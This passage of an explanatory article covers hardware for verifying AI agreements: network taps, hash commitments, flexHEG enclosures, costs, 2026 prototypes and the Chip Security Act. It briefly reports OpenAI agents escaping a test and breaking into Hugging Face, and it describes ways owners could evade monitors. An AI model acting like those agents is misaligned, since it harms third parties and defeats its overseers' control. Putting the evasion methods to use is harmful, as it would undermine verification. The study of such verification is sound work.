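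*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One is the network tap, which copies the data passing through a connection. The others are security features in the AI chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. The paper's argument for separate devices resembles Nvidia's for a separate card. If the same chip runs the AI and checks it, its makers have to trade security against speed, and they may be unable to fix a flaw without replacing the chip.

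In their outline, taps record random samples of the traffic between AI chips or servers. Trusted machines then re-run some of the work to check whether it matches what the owner declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) adds a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the contents of a record without revealing them. Its taps sit at the edge of the data centre and hash everything that enters or leaves.

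Suppose an owner declares that a data centre only answers customers' questions, using a model that the agreement allows. One check might go like this:

1. A customer sends a question, and the model replies.
2. The tap calculates a hash of each message and sends the hashes to the inspector, who records the time.
3. The owner stores the messages.
4. A month later, the inspector picks this exchange at random and asks to check it.
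5. The owner sends the question and reply to a secure verification cluster, which hashes them again. If the owner has changed a single word, the hashes won't match.
6. The cluster gives the same question to the declared model and compares the new reply with the old one.
7. The inspector receives a pass or a fail, but not the text.

If the owner had secretly trained another model and sent it out disguised as replies, the declared model would not produce the same data. The owner could not substitute innocent messages either, because the inspector already had the hashes. If 1% of the messages were fraudulent, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one:

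```
1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95
```

Each side also needs protection from the other. An optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the owner a copy of everything the tap sends to the inspector, so the owner can confirm that the tap sends only hashes. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes doing the re-run on two sets of computers, one supplied and trusted by each side, and comparing the results.

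A tap at the edge of a data centre can catch a secret model leaving, but it does not directly detect the training. An owner who used the model only inside the building might go undetected. Taps between the servers could fill this gap, but they are much harder to build.

### Costs and unsolved problems

Petrie and Aarne think an outside team could develop a working flexHEG system for $10 million to $100 million. They divide the work into four projects:

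| Project | Estimated work |
| --- | --- |
| Enclosure that shows tampering | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 2–4 person-years to study existing chips, then 10–40 to design a new one |
| Accurate record of what the chips computed | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checks of that record | 4 person-years for basic rules, 10 or more for complex ones |

If the parts fit existing servers easily, deployment could take two to four years. If chipmakers had to build them into new AI chips, those chips could take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI development. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

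Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a data centre would add less than 0.01% to its upfront cost, compared with roughly 0.2–1.5% for optical taps inside it. For a $10 billion data centre, that would be less than $1 million at the edge or $20 million to $150 million inside.

The volume of data explains much of the difference. A server connection carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would have to sample the traffic or process it immediately. Optical splitters also can't tap copper, which many connections within a rack use. Cankaya expects hardware for tapping copper to take at least a year to reach manufacturing.

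Even with a complete recording, nobody can yet reliably prove that a group of chips ran only the declared program. Baker and colleagues call this "an unsolved problem". Re-running a model is also imprecise, because the same question does not always produce the same reply. If the inspector allows small differences, the owner may be able to hide data in them.

A more practical problem with the enclosures is that AI hardware often breaks. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run with 466 interruptions in 54 days. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones, so technicians would need a way to make repairs without giving the owner a chance to tamper. Petrie and Aarne also think government attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures.

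None of these devices can monitor a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about. The draft proposal *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* treats hidden data centres as outside its scope and suggests that the solutions are more political than technical. Baker and colleagues propose tracking AI chips from the factory onwards and using whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to look for missing ones.

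### Prototypes and a bill in 2026

Engineers have started to test simpler versions. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tried to distinguish training from ordinary use by measuring only the amount of traffic between servers. On two servers with two GPUs each, training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic per second and answering text questions about 10 kilobytes per second, so they proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second.

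They then tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which servers exchange results much less often. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts still far exceeded the limit. The result is encouraging, but the models were small, and newer training methods might need less communication. The monitor was also ordinary software on the servers it was measuring, so a dishonest owner could easily have falsified its reports.

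Separate hardware could make such reports harder to fake. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that in 2026 Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, built a prototype that uses DPUs, the type of card Sentry runs on, to limit traffic. Amodo has also built a prototype with physical network taps. The company says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is working on a pilot system for re-running AI work.

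The main US bill in this area, the Chip Security Act, has a narrower aim. It would require a way to detect whether exported AI chips had ended up in a forbidden country, but not what the chips were computing. The method could be inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March describes the inspections only as "periodic", which might give those being inspected time to move incriminating items before the inspectors arrived. That version gives the government up to a year after the bill becomes law to introduce the requirement.

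In mid-November Congress was considering whether to include the bill in its annual defence legislation. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

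### What an inspector would need from Sentry

The version of flexHEG closest to Sentry would use a modified network card as the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne consider this the most promising option for an outside team and cite Amazon's Nitro as a model. Like Sentry's BlueField-4, the card would sit on the server's path to the network and could read the machine's memory.

But Sentry's owner writes its rules and can switch it off. The card's attested records are useful to an owner who wants to know what an agent did. An inspector would have to ask whether the owner had turned Sentry off for a week, or sent the forbidden traffic through another card. To make the records convincing, Nvidia and its customers would have to change several things:

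- **Physical protection:** The card would need an enclosure that revealed or resisted tampering. With the card on a workbench, an owner could try to disrupt its voltage at the moment it checked a signature, which can make some chips accept unauthorised software.
- **Keys:** The owner could no longer hold the keys that approve changes to the rules, or be able to extract the key that signs the records.
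- **Independent review:** Experts whom the inspector trusts would have to examine the firmware and compare randomly chosen cards with the published design. A Chinese inspector would be unlikely to accept Nvidia's own list of approved fingerprints.
- **Complete coverage:** The inspector would need evidence that the card ran continuously and that nothing bypassed it, for example through the server's other network cards.

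These changes would make Sentry less useful to its current customers. A company wants to be able to correct a bad rule immediately or turn off a faulty monitor, without asking three governments for their signatures. Building a separate device for inspectors would probably be easier than making one product serve both purposes.

A device for inspectors wouldn't replace Sentry either. In the July 2026 breach, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that the company had intended to run. A flexHEG device might have accurately certified how much computing the test used while the agents were breaking into Hugging Face. Petrie and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the hardware can't determine whether someone is looking for software flaws to repair them or to exploit them.

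### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that governments could use such a system for mass surveillance. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide version would have "significant potential for abuse". They reply that devices which only verify claims would give governments no new power to coerce anyone, and that a determined government can already surveil people comprehensively. This is only partly reassuring, because hardware already in every data centre would make surveillance cheaper and easier to expand. Baker and colleagues offer a more useful safeguard by limiting the checks to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) also requires the design to have no hidden surveillance channels.

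To protect AI companies' trade secrets, the proposals would give inspectors only hashes, signed statements or pass-or-fail results. This protects the companies fairly well from the inspector, but the stored data would be a new target for thieves. Under the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the owner has to keep all the recorded messages, including customers' private conversations, for as long as the agreement requires.

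The devices could also introduce security flaws, as server management controllers have done. Baker and colleagues warn that someone could design a tap for espionage or sabotage. They suggest that all parties use the same simple, open-source design, scan samples of the finished devices and, in many cases, keep them off the internet. These precautions would help, but specialised security hardware has a poor record. Baker and colleagues mention that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, despite its high security certification.

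An enclosure that can destroy an AI chip is an especially attractive target for sabotage. Petrie and colleagues would therefore keep the self-destruct mechanism completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The last objection is that whoever controls the rules could use them against rivals. If three countries could approve an update, they might agree to shut down a fourth country's chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for major changes and guaranteeing a minimum level of use that no update could take away. But if that permanent guarantee contained a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the chip owners' cooperation. Taps that only record traffic largely avoid the risk of misuse against rivals, because they can't switch anything off. If they revealed a violation, the other countries would still have to decide how to respond.
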